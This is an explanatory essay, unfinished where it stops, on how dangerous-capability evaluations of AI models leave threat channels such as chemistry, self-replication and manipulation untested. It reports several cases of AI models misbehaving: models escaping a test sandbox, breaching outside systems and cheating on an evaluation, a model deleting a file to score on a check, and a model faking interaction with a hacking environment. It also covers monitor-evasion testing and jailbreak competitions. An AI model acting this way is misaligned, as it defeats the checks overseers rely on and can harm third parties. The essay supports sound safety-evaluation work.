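# Dangerous-capability tests that cover only one threat channel

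## What a threat channel is and how test suites are built

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, either when someone uses it to do damage or when it acts on its own. Typical subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, and the ability to operate and spread without human control. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, usually before a release, and the results help them decide whether the public can use the model and under what restrictions.

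Suppose a developer tests a new model for dangerous capabilities in biology. The model fails to troubleshoot a virology protocol and gets most questions about pathogens wrong, so the test finds no dangerous capability. But nobody has checked whether the model can break into the control software of a water utility. The model may still be dangerous even if the biology result is accurate.

A *threat channel* is a route by which a model's ability could lead to severe harm. The term is not standard, and the literature uses "risk domain", "threat pathway" and "threat vector" for roughly the same idea. An *evaluation suite* is a set of tests assembled to inform one decision about risk, such as whether to release a model. A *coverage gap* is a plausible threat channel, or part of one, on which the suite gives no usable evidence. In the example above, cyberattack is the coverage gap, and improving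 the biology test would not close it.

Evaluators disagree about how to handle such gaps. Some would test a few channels in depth and accept the rest as unknown. Others want a test for every plausible channel. There is also a case for inferring a model's ability in untested channels from its general capability. Much of the disagreement is over the factual question of whether a model that is weak in one channel tends to be weak in the others.

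Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its environment and running copies of itself). In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini models in several such areas. Later accounts disagree on whether those tests covered biological threats. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, lists their coverage as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological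 and nuclear (CBRN) risks, whereas *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) says they left biological threats out. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has, by their count, 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They did so partly because, they argued, existing evaluations tested a small number of specific risk pathways, so a low score did not guarantee safety across the broad range of possible misuse.

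### Domain, stage and form

A suite is most visibly narrow in its choice of risk domains, such as biology, chemistry, cyber, manipulation or autonomy. There is no agreed list of these domains. The list in Shevlane and colleagues includes both fields of attack, such as cyber-offence, and abilities useful in almost any attack, such as long-horizon planning. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses seven areas, combining biology and chemistry and listing collusion separately. A claim that a suite covers every domain therefore depends on the quality of the list used.

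An attack within a domain runs through stages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, divides the creation of a biological threat into ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification (for instance, a social-engineering campaign that makes an attack more disruptive). For cyberattacks, Li and colleagues use the stages of reconnaissance, weaponisation, exploitation and post-exploitation. They deliberately limited their biology questions about release mainly to the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism, because more detailed material on releasing a pandemic pathogen might itself help an attacker. This is sensible for a public benchmark, but it leaves a coverage gap that readers will miss if they take the biology score as a measure of biological risk in general.

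Ackerman and colleagues take the point about stages further. They describe a hypothetical model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions on tacit knowledge (the know-how that researchers normally pick up at the bench), but whose correct answers to the other 25% add up to fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task. The model would be dangerous despite its reassuring average score. They also observe that important parts of a biological attack fall outside biology. An attacker has to choose a target and avoid detection, and these choices interact with the science, since the choice of pathogen affects the choice of target and different production methods need different kinds of secrecy. A question set confined to the life sciences would leave this out. Ackerman and colleagues propose a hierarchy that runs from broad categories of activity down to individual prompts. Its pilot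 version covers only bacteria, whereas Li and colleagues concentrated on transmissible agents such as influenza and smallpox, so two suites labelled "biology" can overlap rather little.

Then there is the form of the test. An evaluator can put multiple-choice questions to a model, hold a long conversation with it, show it images, give it software tools and a goal, or measure how much it helps human volunteers. Two biology results in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, show how much the form can matter. In one study, non-experts with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial with 153 participants working in a real laboratory, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed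 the multistage work. Someone who had seen only the written test would have reported substantial help, and someone who had seen only the laboratory trial would have reported little. (A non-significant result still leaves room for a modest effect.)

In that pair, the cheaper test gave the more alarming result, but a test can also understate the risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining an AI agent (a model that plans and uses software by itself) with specialised biological design software may reveal abilities that are not apparent when evaluators test either one alone. This implies that a chat-only biology test can miss a threat channel within biology. The brief calls its concerns preliminary and bases them on expert consultation and published work, not its own experiment.

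### From a decision down to a task

Most untested channels are unintended results of ordinary design choices. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written by practitioners at the firm Pattern Labs, describes those choices in order. Evaluators start with the decision that the tests will inform, move to a threat model and a concrete risk scenario, derive the critical capability, set a threshold, and only then design the model's task. The paper follows one example through all of these steps.

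A decision maker has to decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The worry is that software developers without cybersecurity expertise could use it to attack critical infrastructure. Experts will interpret the results, and the decision maker is concerned only with the coming year and their own jurisdiction. The test suite therefore excludes attacks abroad and anything that becomes feasible in the second year. The largest exclusion comes from the initial statement of the problem, which covers only cyberattacks. The deployment decision concerns the whole system, which might also be able to help with a pathogen or a fraud, but no later step will add those domains to the suite.

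The next step is the *threat model*, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Two threat models in the same domain can differ in almost everything else. For example, AI might raise security experts to the level of a state's cyber programme, or it might let ordinary programmers build automated attack tools. A risk scenario adds details such as the target and the time frame. In one scenario from Gekker and colleagues, an expert uses AI to build malware comparable to Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and attacks a nuclear reactor with it out of personal resentment. In the running example, the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, so it doesn't need a nuclear scenario. The decision maker then excludes outside attackers and considers only insiders, meaning developers who work at the infrastructure in question.

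Most threat models call for several abilities, and test designers have to choose which to measure. Gekker and colleagues favour abilities that remove a *bottleneck* (a step that an actor must complete but usually can't without help), handle the hardest part of the work, or let an attack scale up. The insider in the example can already program and already knows the network, so neither general coding skill nor reconnaissance from outside is critical. That leaves lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network, while keeping the ability to run malicious code. Tests of this ability alone would miss a model that could talk an employee into handing over a password, because they don't measure persuasion.

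The *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer or authority treats a model as dangerous in a channel. Crossing it need not lead to a ban. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), for example, describes the point at which biological capabilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that is easy to measure, corresponds closely to the threat model, and leaves experts little to argue about once the results are in. For the example, they propose that the system produce code that moves laterally and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. This threshold depends on an unstated assumption about how many times an attacker will try. A model with an 8% success rate falls below it, yet an insider with twenty independent and undetected attempts would have about an 81% chance (1 −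 0.92²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Even if the earlier steps are sound, the task itself can fail to measure the intended ability. Suppose the aim is to learn whether a model can discover new software vulnerabilities, and the task is to find a flaw in some code and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model may remember the solution if the flaw appears in its training data, or look it up if it has internet access. Cutting off the internet prevents the lookup but makes the test unlike a real attack, since real attackers are online. Gekker and colleagues note that Phuong and colleagues ran their evaluations without internet access for safety reasons and acknowledged that this made them less realistic. Tasks that involve text, images or direct action on a computer also draw on different abilities, and probably need separate tests.

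Each exclusion in the example is defensible. The problem arises when people interpret the result back up the chain and take "does not reach the threshold for lateral movement by insiders" to mean "safe to deploy". Gekker and colleagues concede that it is usually impossible to define all threat models in advance, and they recommend revising the models as the suite develops. Their guidance comes from practice, and they leave its experimental validation to future work. Even without that validation, if evaluators record what they excluded at each step, the decision maker can see coverage gaps that a score alone does not show.

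### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The steps above concern *capability*, what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. *Propensity* is what a model tends to do by default. *Safety by Measurement*, a literature review (Grey and Segerie, 2025), gives the example of a model that can write malicious code but does so only when a user directs it to. Its coding skill and its ordinary behaviour have to be assessed separately, because neither reveals the other. *Safeguards* are the measures a developer uses to make harmful use harder: training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limiting access.

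The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes maximal capability evaluations, which look for the upper limit of a harmful ability before safeguards are in place, from safeguard evaluations, which look at what a user can still get out of the model afterwards. Grey and Segerie add control evaluations, which test whether safety measures hold when the model itself tries to get around them.

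Refusal and inability both produce a low score, so confusing them can give a false picture of where a model is dangerous. If a developer has trained a model to decline questions about pathogens but not about network intrusion, the model will look weak in biology and strong in cyber because of its refusal training, not because of any difference in ability. For this reason, some developers keep versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions, for testing only. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends this practice, partly because even attackers with few resources can often get past refusals.

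A model can be dangerous without being misaligned, since an obedient model may serve a malicious user, and a misaligned model may not be dangerous. In one case that involved both, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as reported by CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The evaluation was meant to measure a capability, but the incident also revealed a propensity, and the harm required both. Because misuse and misalignment are hard to rule out, Shevlane and colleagues propose the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. This rule relies heavily on capability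 tests, because a threat channel they miss goes unguarded by default.

### What a clean result is worth

A test can miss an ability even within the channel it covers. *Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. If evaluators do too little of it, a capable model looks harmless. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Attackers keep learning such techniques after release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing a margin for later improvement or putting an expiry date on the result.

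Evaluators rarely test the hazardous act itself and instead use a *proxy test*, a cheaper or safer task that stands in for it. The WMDP questions are proxies. Li and colleagues chose knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous knowledge, then removed sensitive and export-controlled material. In their reading, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The inference from a low score applies to the knowledge that the questions sample, so it is weaker for topics with few questions.

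*Sensitivity* is the probability that a test detects a dangerous ability when the model has it. It determines how far a clean result should lower anyone's concern. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a model is dangerous in some channel, and *s* the sensitivity of the test, and assume for simplicity that the test never raises a false alarm. After a clean result the probability is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

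With *p* at 10% and *s* at 0.8, the probability falls to about 2%, not to zero. Grey and Segerie make the general point that an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. In a channel with no test, *s* is zero and the probability stays at 10%, so a more careful biology test does not change the probability for an untested channel such as cyberattack.

That last statement holds only if a biology result gives no information about cyberattack ability, and it may well give some. An ability is *localised in tasks* when it is high in some channels and low in others, so a score in one channel is little guide to the rest. The usual alternative is a *general capability factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks. If such a factor also governs dangerous abilities, finding no danger in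 biology makes danger in cyber less likely too, and a model that scores poorly on benchmarks generally needs less testing in each channel.

Localisation can also describe where knowledge or skill sits inside a model. Knowledge or skill is *localised in weights* when it depends on a separable part of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer could then remove hazardous knowledge and leave the rest of the model largely unchanged. This is called unlearning, and Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to measure how well it works. Either kind of localisation can occur without the other. A model may be strong in biology and weak in cyber although the same parameters serve both, and two abilities that depend on quite different parameters may still improve together from one model to the next because developers train larger models on more data of every kind.

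## Which channels current suites test and which they leave out

Evaluators have no agreed list of threat channels, but European regulators have had to write one. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", a status that depends largely on how much computation was used to train them. A Code of Practice turns those duties into commitments. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes the Code's scope. The Code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, CBRN risks and loss of control. It also lists thirteen capabilities, among them evading human oversight and automated AI research, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate or to collude with other AI systems. The lists are explicitly non-exhaustive, and the Code does not specify which capabilities contribute to which risk.

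Measured against that list, the tests that developers and outside groups reported in late 2026 cover some channels heavily and others hardly at all.

### What developers and outside testers report

Biology gets some of the most laborious tests. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In its biology tests, participants worked through scenarios with the model's help, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and graders scored their reports. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* from Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's tests. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second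 biology threshold. thezvi agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it.

Outside testers often examine a channel that the developer already tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers OpenAI's newest flagship model, including its abilities relevant to biological misuse and the safeguards against that misuse. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability. In a test on evading screening, an early variant with the surrounding filters switched off rarely refused requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The finding was useful, but it deepened coverage of a channel OpenAI was already testing.

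Many tests cover cyberattack. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 lists four (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym), and the company has since added results from a benchmark of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards.

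Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. The article is about hacking, but it does not establish that the process is limited to hacking. Because the process is classified, outsiders would have trouble finding out which channels a clean result covered.

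Developers also test whether a model can automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and what the company calls AI self-improvement. According to the results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had deployed externally that reached the company's High threshold for self-improvement. The related model Sol did not reach it.

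METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. thezvi cites this estimate in objecting to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant autonomy threshold. The estimate concerns a later internal model, but he considers the two reasonably close in ability. Better coverage would not settle this dispute, because the channel already has tests and the two sides disagree about what the evidence means for the threshold.

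Loss of control is harder to classify because most of the tests measure propensity rather than capability. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. A model that was able to escape but didn't would do well on this test. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

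OpenAI directly tests one ability in this area, monitor evasion, which means getting past the systems that watch a model's reasoning and actions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about a dozen pages to the subject and also includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models.

For several models, outsiders can compare these accounts with the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests. It sorts catastrophic risks into chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has no category for offensive cyber ability. Its chemical and biological benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards resist attack. A model that rarely gives way gets a low score, even if it knows a lot about pathogens.

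The table below compares these testers' reported tests with the channels in the EU Code. "Not reported" means that no test for that channel appears in the tester's published headings. The table would therefore miss a test that was published under another name or that the company kept private. "Unclear" means that the public accounts cited here do not show whether the tester covered that channel.

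| Threat channel | In the EU Code | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes, under CBRN | Tested | Tested | Partly tested (safeguards) |
| Chemistry | Yes, under CBRN | Not reported, though rated together with biology | Unclear | Partly tested (safeguards) |
| Radiological and nuclear | Yes, under CBRN | Not reported | Unclear | Not reported |
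| Offensive cyber | Yes | Tested | Tested | Not reported |
| Manipulation of people | Yes | Partly tested (deceiving users) | Unclear | Tested |
| Automated AI research | Yes, as a capability | Tested | Tested | Not reported |
| Evading oversight | Yes, as a capability | Tested | Partly tested (sandbox escape) | Partly tested (cheating on tasks) |
| Self-replication | Yes, as a capability | Not reported | Unclear | Not reported |

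The table has no column for Google DeepMind. Business Standard reports that the company's Gemini documentation contains separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities, but this description is too general to sort by channel. Gray Swan lists eight results for the company's Gemini 4 Neon and 16 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so coverage varies between models even within one tracker.

The entry for manipulation needs some care because the tests in OpenAI's September card concern honesty towards the user, for example whether a model admits that its search tool is broken. A model could be scrupulously honest in this way and still be very good at persuading a stranger to hand over money.

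### Chemistry inside a shared category

A suite can seem to cover a channel, such as chemistry, because of its category labels. OpenAI gives each model a single rating for "biological and chemical" capabilities, but in the GPT-6.2 card, the headings for the tests that decide this rating refer only to biological capabilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved life-science organisations. It lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", but none is identified as a chemistry test. Their subjects include virology troubleshooting, the packaging of a virus used in gene therapy, protein function, and the entry of coronaviruses into cells.

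OpenAI can evidently test chemistry, because the same document includes a medicinal chemistry test among its measures of *beneficial* ability. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the model's score as 49.6%, up from 28.9% for the previous version. The model's useful chemistry therefore appears to have improved a good deal, but there is little public evidence about its dangerous chemistry. Some of the eight tests may contain chemical questions, and OpenAI may have run others. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautions that its tests measure specific abilities and don't fully assess a model's capacity for biological harm, a caution that applies even more strongly to chemistry.

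The joint rating offers some protection, because a model rated High for its biology results gets the same label for chemistry, and presumably the safeguards that go with it. The danger is that a model does poorly on eight biology tests and receives a low joint rating, but is still good at making toxic chemicals. How likely that is depends on whether ability in the two fields rises together.

### What the public benchmarks contain

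Anyone who judged coverage by counting questions in well-known benchmarks would get a much bleaker picture. Prandi and colleagues did this count. They first reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks developers used. They then picked six:

- MMLU, exam-style questions in 57 subjects (115,700 questions)
- BBQ, a test of social bias (58,492)
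- CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning (10,962)
- Big Bench Hard, a set of varied and difficult tasks (6,511)
- Humanity's Last Exam, questions written by experts (2,500)
- TruthfulQA, questions designed to draw out common falsehoods (790)

That makes 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 with the capabilities and propensities in the Code, and the researchers compared three language models against those labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect. The researchers then used it to label the whole collection.

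On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. These figures average the six benchmarks' separate shares so that MMLU doesn't dominate the result. A question can carry several labels, so the shares for all labels add up to more than 100%. Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber ability, 17 tested CBRN ability and five tested autonomy. None tested self-replication, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems or evasion of human oversight.

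Even the large question counts are less reliable than they look. MMLU supplies 88,648 of the questions on hallucination, because the method treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Processing images and other non-text material is the best-covered capability, with 9,502 questions, but most of those describe a picture in words.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the Code's four risks. They report 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because nearly all of its 171,846 questions test hallucination or social bias, and only 642 test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. A model that never hallucinates and has no social bias might still be an excellent manipulator, so manipulation looks like another poorly covered channel despite the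 88.2% figure. The CBRN figure has the same weakness, since only 17 of its 3,396 questions are about CBRN.

The small counts are also uncertain. If the study's count of 31 cyber questions is right, a sample of 597 would contain one only about a tenth of the time, so the experts' sample provides almost no evidence of how well the model recognises cyber questions. Misclassifying one question in 10,000 across the whole collection would add or remove about 19 questions, more than the entire CBRN count. The researchers argue that gaps this large would remain even with a good deal of misclassification. That seems right for the broad picture, since benchmarks like MMLU were not designed to test whether a model can copy itself to another server.

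The study's six benchmarks are mostly general ones, built to measure knowledge and reasoning or to detect bias and falsehoods, so the absence of self-replication tests among them does not show that developers leave it untested. The researchers' survey of documentation found that OpenAI and Anthropic both use a biosecurity test, SecureBio, which is not among the six. The six do include Humanity's Last Exam, although it appeared in none of the documents the researchers reviewed.

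Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised, often confidential tests from groups such as METR and Apollo, but reply that confidential work does not help public accountability. That answer was fair in August 2025 but has weakened since. Their collection has no questions on automated AI research, yet by November 2026 OpenAI had publicly rated a model High in that channel. The answer still holds for self-replication, which the OpenAI cards do not cover under any heading.

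The study shows that a developer could publish excellent results on tens of thousands of familiar benchmark questions and still provide almost no evidence on three of the four risks the Code names, or on any of the four under a stricter reading of manipulation.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

A suite can also test a channel in a form that doesn't match how people would use the model. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and scores based on refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. In its main example, as described by Business Standard, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, then turns this into a romance scam over several messages. Each question might look harmless alone, but the whole conversation suggests that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

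Anthropic's remedy is to have a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, so each conversation can go differently. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. The company also wants evaluators to count unnecessary refusals, because a model that refuses every question about self-harm gets a perfect refusal score without helping anyone in distress.

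Testing over several turns matters most for manipulation, since a fraud usually takes more than one message. It matters less for vulnerability discovery, where tests already give a model tools and a long task. OpenAI's September card and Gray Swan's chemical and biological benchmarks already include multi-turn attacks on the model's safeguards. The romance-scam example doesn't show how often a model passes a single-prompt test and then fails in conversation.

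Some evidence on repeated attempts comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, in which people tried to get models to break their rules. Across 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of attempts succeeded. Yet 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, got at least one success. An evaluator who reported only the first figure would leave readers with a rosier impression than one who reported the second, and both describe the same competition. (Participants were motivated and could try many times, so 26% is no estimate of what ordinary users would manage.)

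Refusals can also distort capability scores. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI changed only what it will answer and who may use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Infobae reports, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. Both scores fall below the 80% that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability, but GPT-Rosalind-6 rose to 85.0% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to allow for knowledge that refusals might hide. This adjustment may overstate the model's knowledge, since it might have got some of the refused questions wrong.

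### Why coverage drifts towards what is easy to test

Much of the pattern in the table makes sense given how hard each kind of answer is to grade. In Anthropic's test of published vulnerabilities, each flaw is already known, so a computer can check whether the model found it, and can repeat this nearly two thousand times. In biology, the same company needed graders to judge whether a written plan was feasible. If each of the 16 participants in a scenario used the full 16 hours that the card mentions, one scenario took 256 hours of their time before grading began. Manipulation is harder still to grade, because the outcome is a change in what another person believes or does.

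AI judges could make such marking cheaper, and developers increasingly use them. Business Standard lists some of the faults Anthropic found in these judges, which may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers, or rate a response as safe because it contains a warning, even when it also contains the harmful details. In a separate Anthropic benchmark on judging proposals for AI safety research, the tested model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. That is a different task from grading dangerous answers, but the result gives little reason to hand over marking in channels where experts themselves have to use judgement.

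Short deadlines also limit which channels get tested. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted a final report on 13 November. The model was released on 17 November. An organisation with biology benchmarks ready can do a lot in under three weeks, but it would struggle to invent and validate a test for a channel that nobody had measured before. Evaluators therefore tend to test what their existing tools cover, even when everyone involved would like wider coverage.

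Secrecy adds a difficulty that money cannot easily remove. Test designers have to avoid publishing a manual for attackers, so WMDP has deliberate gaps. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to stop them from entering training data. Either way, outsiders cannot inspect the questions to see which parts of a channel they cover. Secrecy plausibly also explains some of the silence on nuclear weapons, since governments classify much of the relevant knowledge, though the developers' headings give no reason for it.

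The easy tests also become saturated, which means that models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate them. Constantin cites David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing firm Armadin, who said that his AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Saturation differs from a coverage gap because a model's full marks on a hacking test still flag it as a risk, and OpenAI already rates its newest models Critical in cybersecurity, the top level of its scale. But evaluators can no longer tell how much more dangerous the next model is. They need a harder cyber test for that, and building one can easily take effort away from channels that have no test at all.

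Some computer security certificates have for decades covered less than buyers suppose. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard that many governments rely on when they buy IT products, a laboratory evaluates a product against a document called the Security Target. The vendor writes this document, which specifies the parts to be evaluated, and the certificate covers only those parts. Patel (2026), a former evaluator, points out in *SoK* that a product can be certified even though nobody has examined its most-used features, if the vendor left them out of the Security Target.

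Patel describes two ways the boundary of an evaluation can be too narrow. A vendor may leave out parts that customers depend on, or it may assign security functions to the surrounding environment, for instance by stating that a company's own directory will handle authentication. The laboratory then assumes the function works and does not test it. Each such step may be reasonable, but enough of them "hollow the evaluation out". The same problem arises in AI when a suite excludes a channel because some safeguard will handle it, and then does not test the safeguard.

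Commercial pressure can widen the scope of an evaluation as well as narrow it. Patel writes that marketing departments often want to certify as much as possible, while consultants may aim for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate. When vendors draw the boundary too broadly, evaluations stall because nobody can produce evidence for third-party components. The resulting advice is to ask at the outset whether evidence exists for everything inside the boundary. That is sensible for anyone who wants an evaluation to finish, but it favours whatever is easiest to document. An AI developer who followed it would keep the vulnerability test and drop the one on manipulation.

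Patel notes that a successful connection is easy to prove because a recording of the network traffic shows it. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted channel, the recording shows that the connection closed but not why. Failures in dangerous-capability tests are also hard to explain. If a model fails to produce a working exploit, it may lack the skill, it may have refused, or the test environment may have been broken. Finding the cause takes more effort than recording a success, especially in unfamiliar channels.

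The study is limited as evidence because it draws on published documents and one person's work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and it does not estimate how common each failure is. The incentives also differ somewhat from those in AI testing. Vendors pay for Common Criteria certificates because buyers require them, whereas AI developers run many tests on their own models and sometimes announce that one has crossed a threshold.

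The American branch of the scheme now requires "exact conformance" to try to stop vendors from choosing convenient boundaries. Every product in a category must be evaluated against exactly the same published requirements. A similar rule for AI models would prevent a developer from quietly dropping chemistry. It would also make the choice of required channels far more important, because any channel left out would go untested in every model.

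## The case for testing a few channels in depth

Requiring every developer to test the same channels only helps if evaluators can test each of them well, and good tests are slow and expensive. One response is for evaluators to deliberately limit testing to the few channels where a model could do the most damage, test those thoroughly, and state openly that they know little about the rest.

The argument for testing a few channels in depth is that poor tests mislead the people who rely on them, good tests need more time and access than evaluators have, and most of the severe harm would come through a few channels. A more ambitious argument is that one well-chosen test can replace many even within a channel, because an attacker who can't complete the hardest step can't complete the attack.

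### What poor tests do to a decision

A clean result from an insensitive test is very weak evidence of safety. By the formula given earlier, if a test has a sensitivity of 0.2, a clean result lowers a 10% probability of danger only to about 8%. A decision maker who sees "tested, no danger found" next to a channel will probably think it is much safer than that, whereas a blank entry would at least prompt them to ask about the channel.

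Poor tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that compared an AI system's output with the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, produced an empty output and got a nearly perfect score. In a hacking challenge that was evidently in the training data, a model wrote a command and the output it expected, then submitted the right answer without interacting with the test environment. Several evaluators have also used problems from a well-known hacking competition, some of which are general computer science puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze. Such errors can lead to needless restrictions, and Gekker and colleagues warn that people may no longer trust the tests by the time a real danger appears.

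Avoiding such faults takes work in every channel. Evaluators have to write tasks that no model has seen, check whether a model can pass in an easier way than intended, and set several tasks for the same ability so that one lucky success doesn't decide the result. A team that tests ten channels will do less of this work in each.

Gekker and colleagues partly support this view by advising evaluators to prioritize abilities that "act as critical bottlenecks for threat actors". But they also write that "a single high-quality evaluation rarely yields meaningful conclusions", and they recommend varying the tasks in a suite in case AI systems improve unevenly. Their advice is about choosing tests once someone has picked a threat model, so it doesn't justify ignoring the other channels.

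### Time, access and money

Some outside testers now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026. Researchers often share a single capped connection to the model with other testers, so they run out of allowance before finishing a large test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

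Tests also become more expensive as models improve. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, fifty tasks would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, not counting the cost of running models on them.

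Tests also take considerable work to design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, estimates that turning an abstract capability threshold into a relevant set of tests takes "an enormous amount of threat modeling". It adds that developers can't run evaluations constantly, even though a model might cross a threshold between rounds of testing.

Some of this scarcity is the developers' own choice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards, so a developer can evidently choose to lengthen the schedule. Access has also improved for a few groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces on-site work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But those assessments concern alignment, safeguards and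 monitoring, so they may do little for capability tests in biology or cyber. And a longer schedule would not by itself produce more people who can judge whether a virology protocol would work.

### How OpenAI chooses its channels

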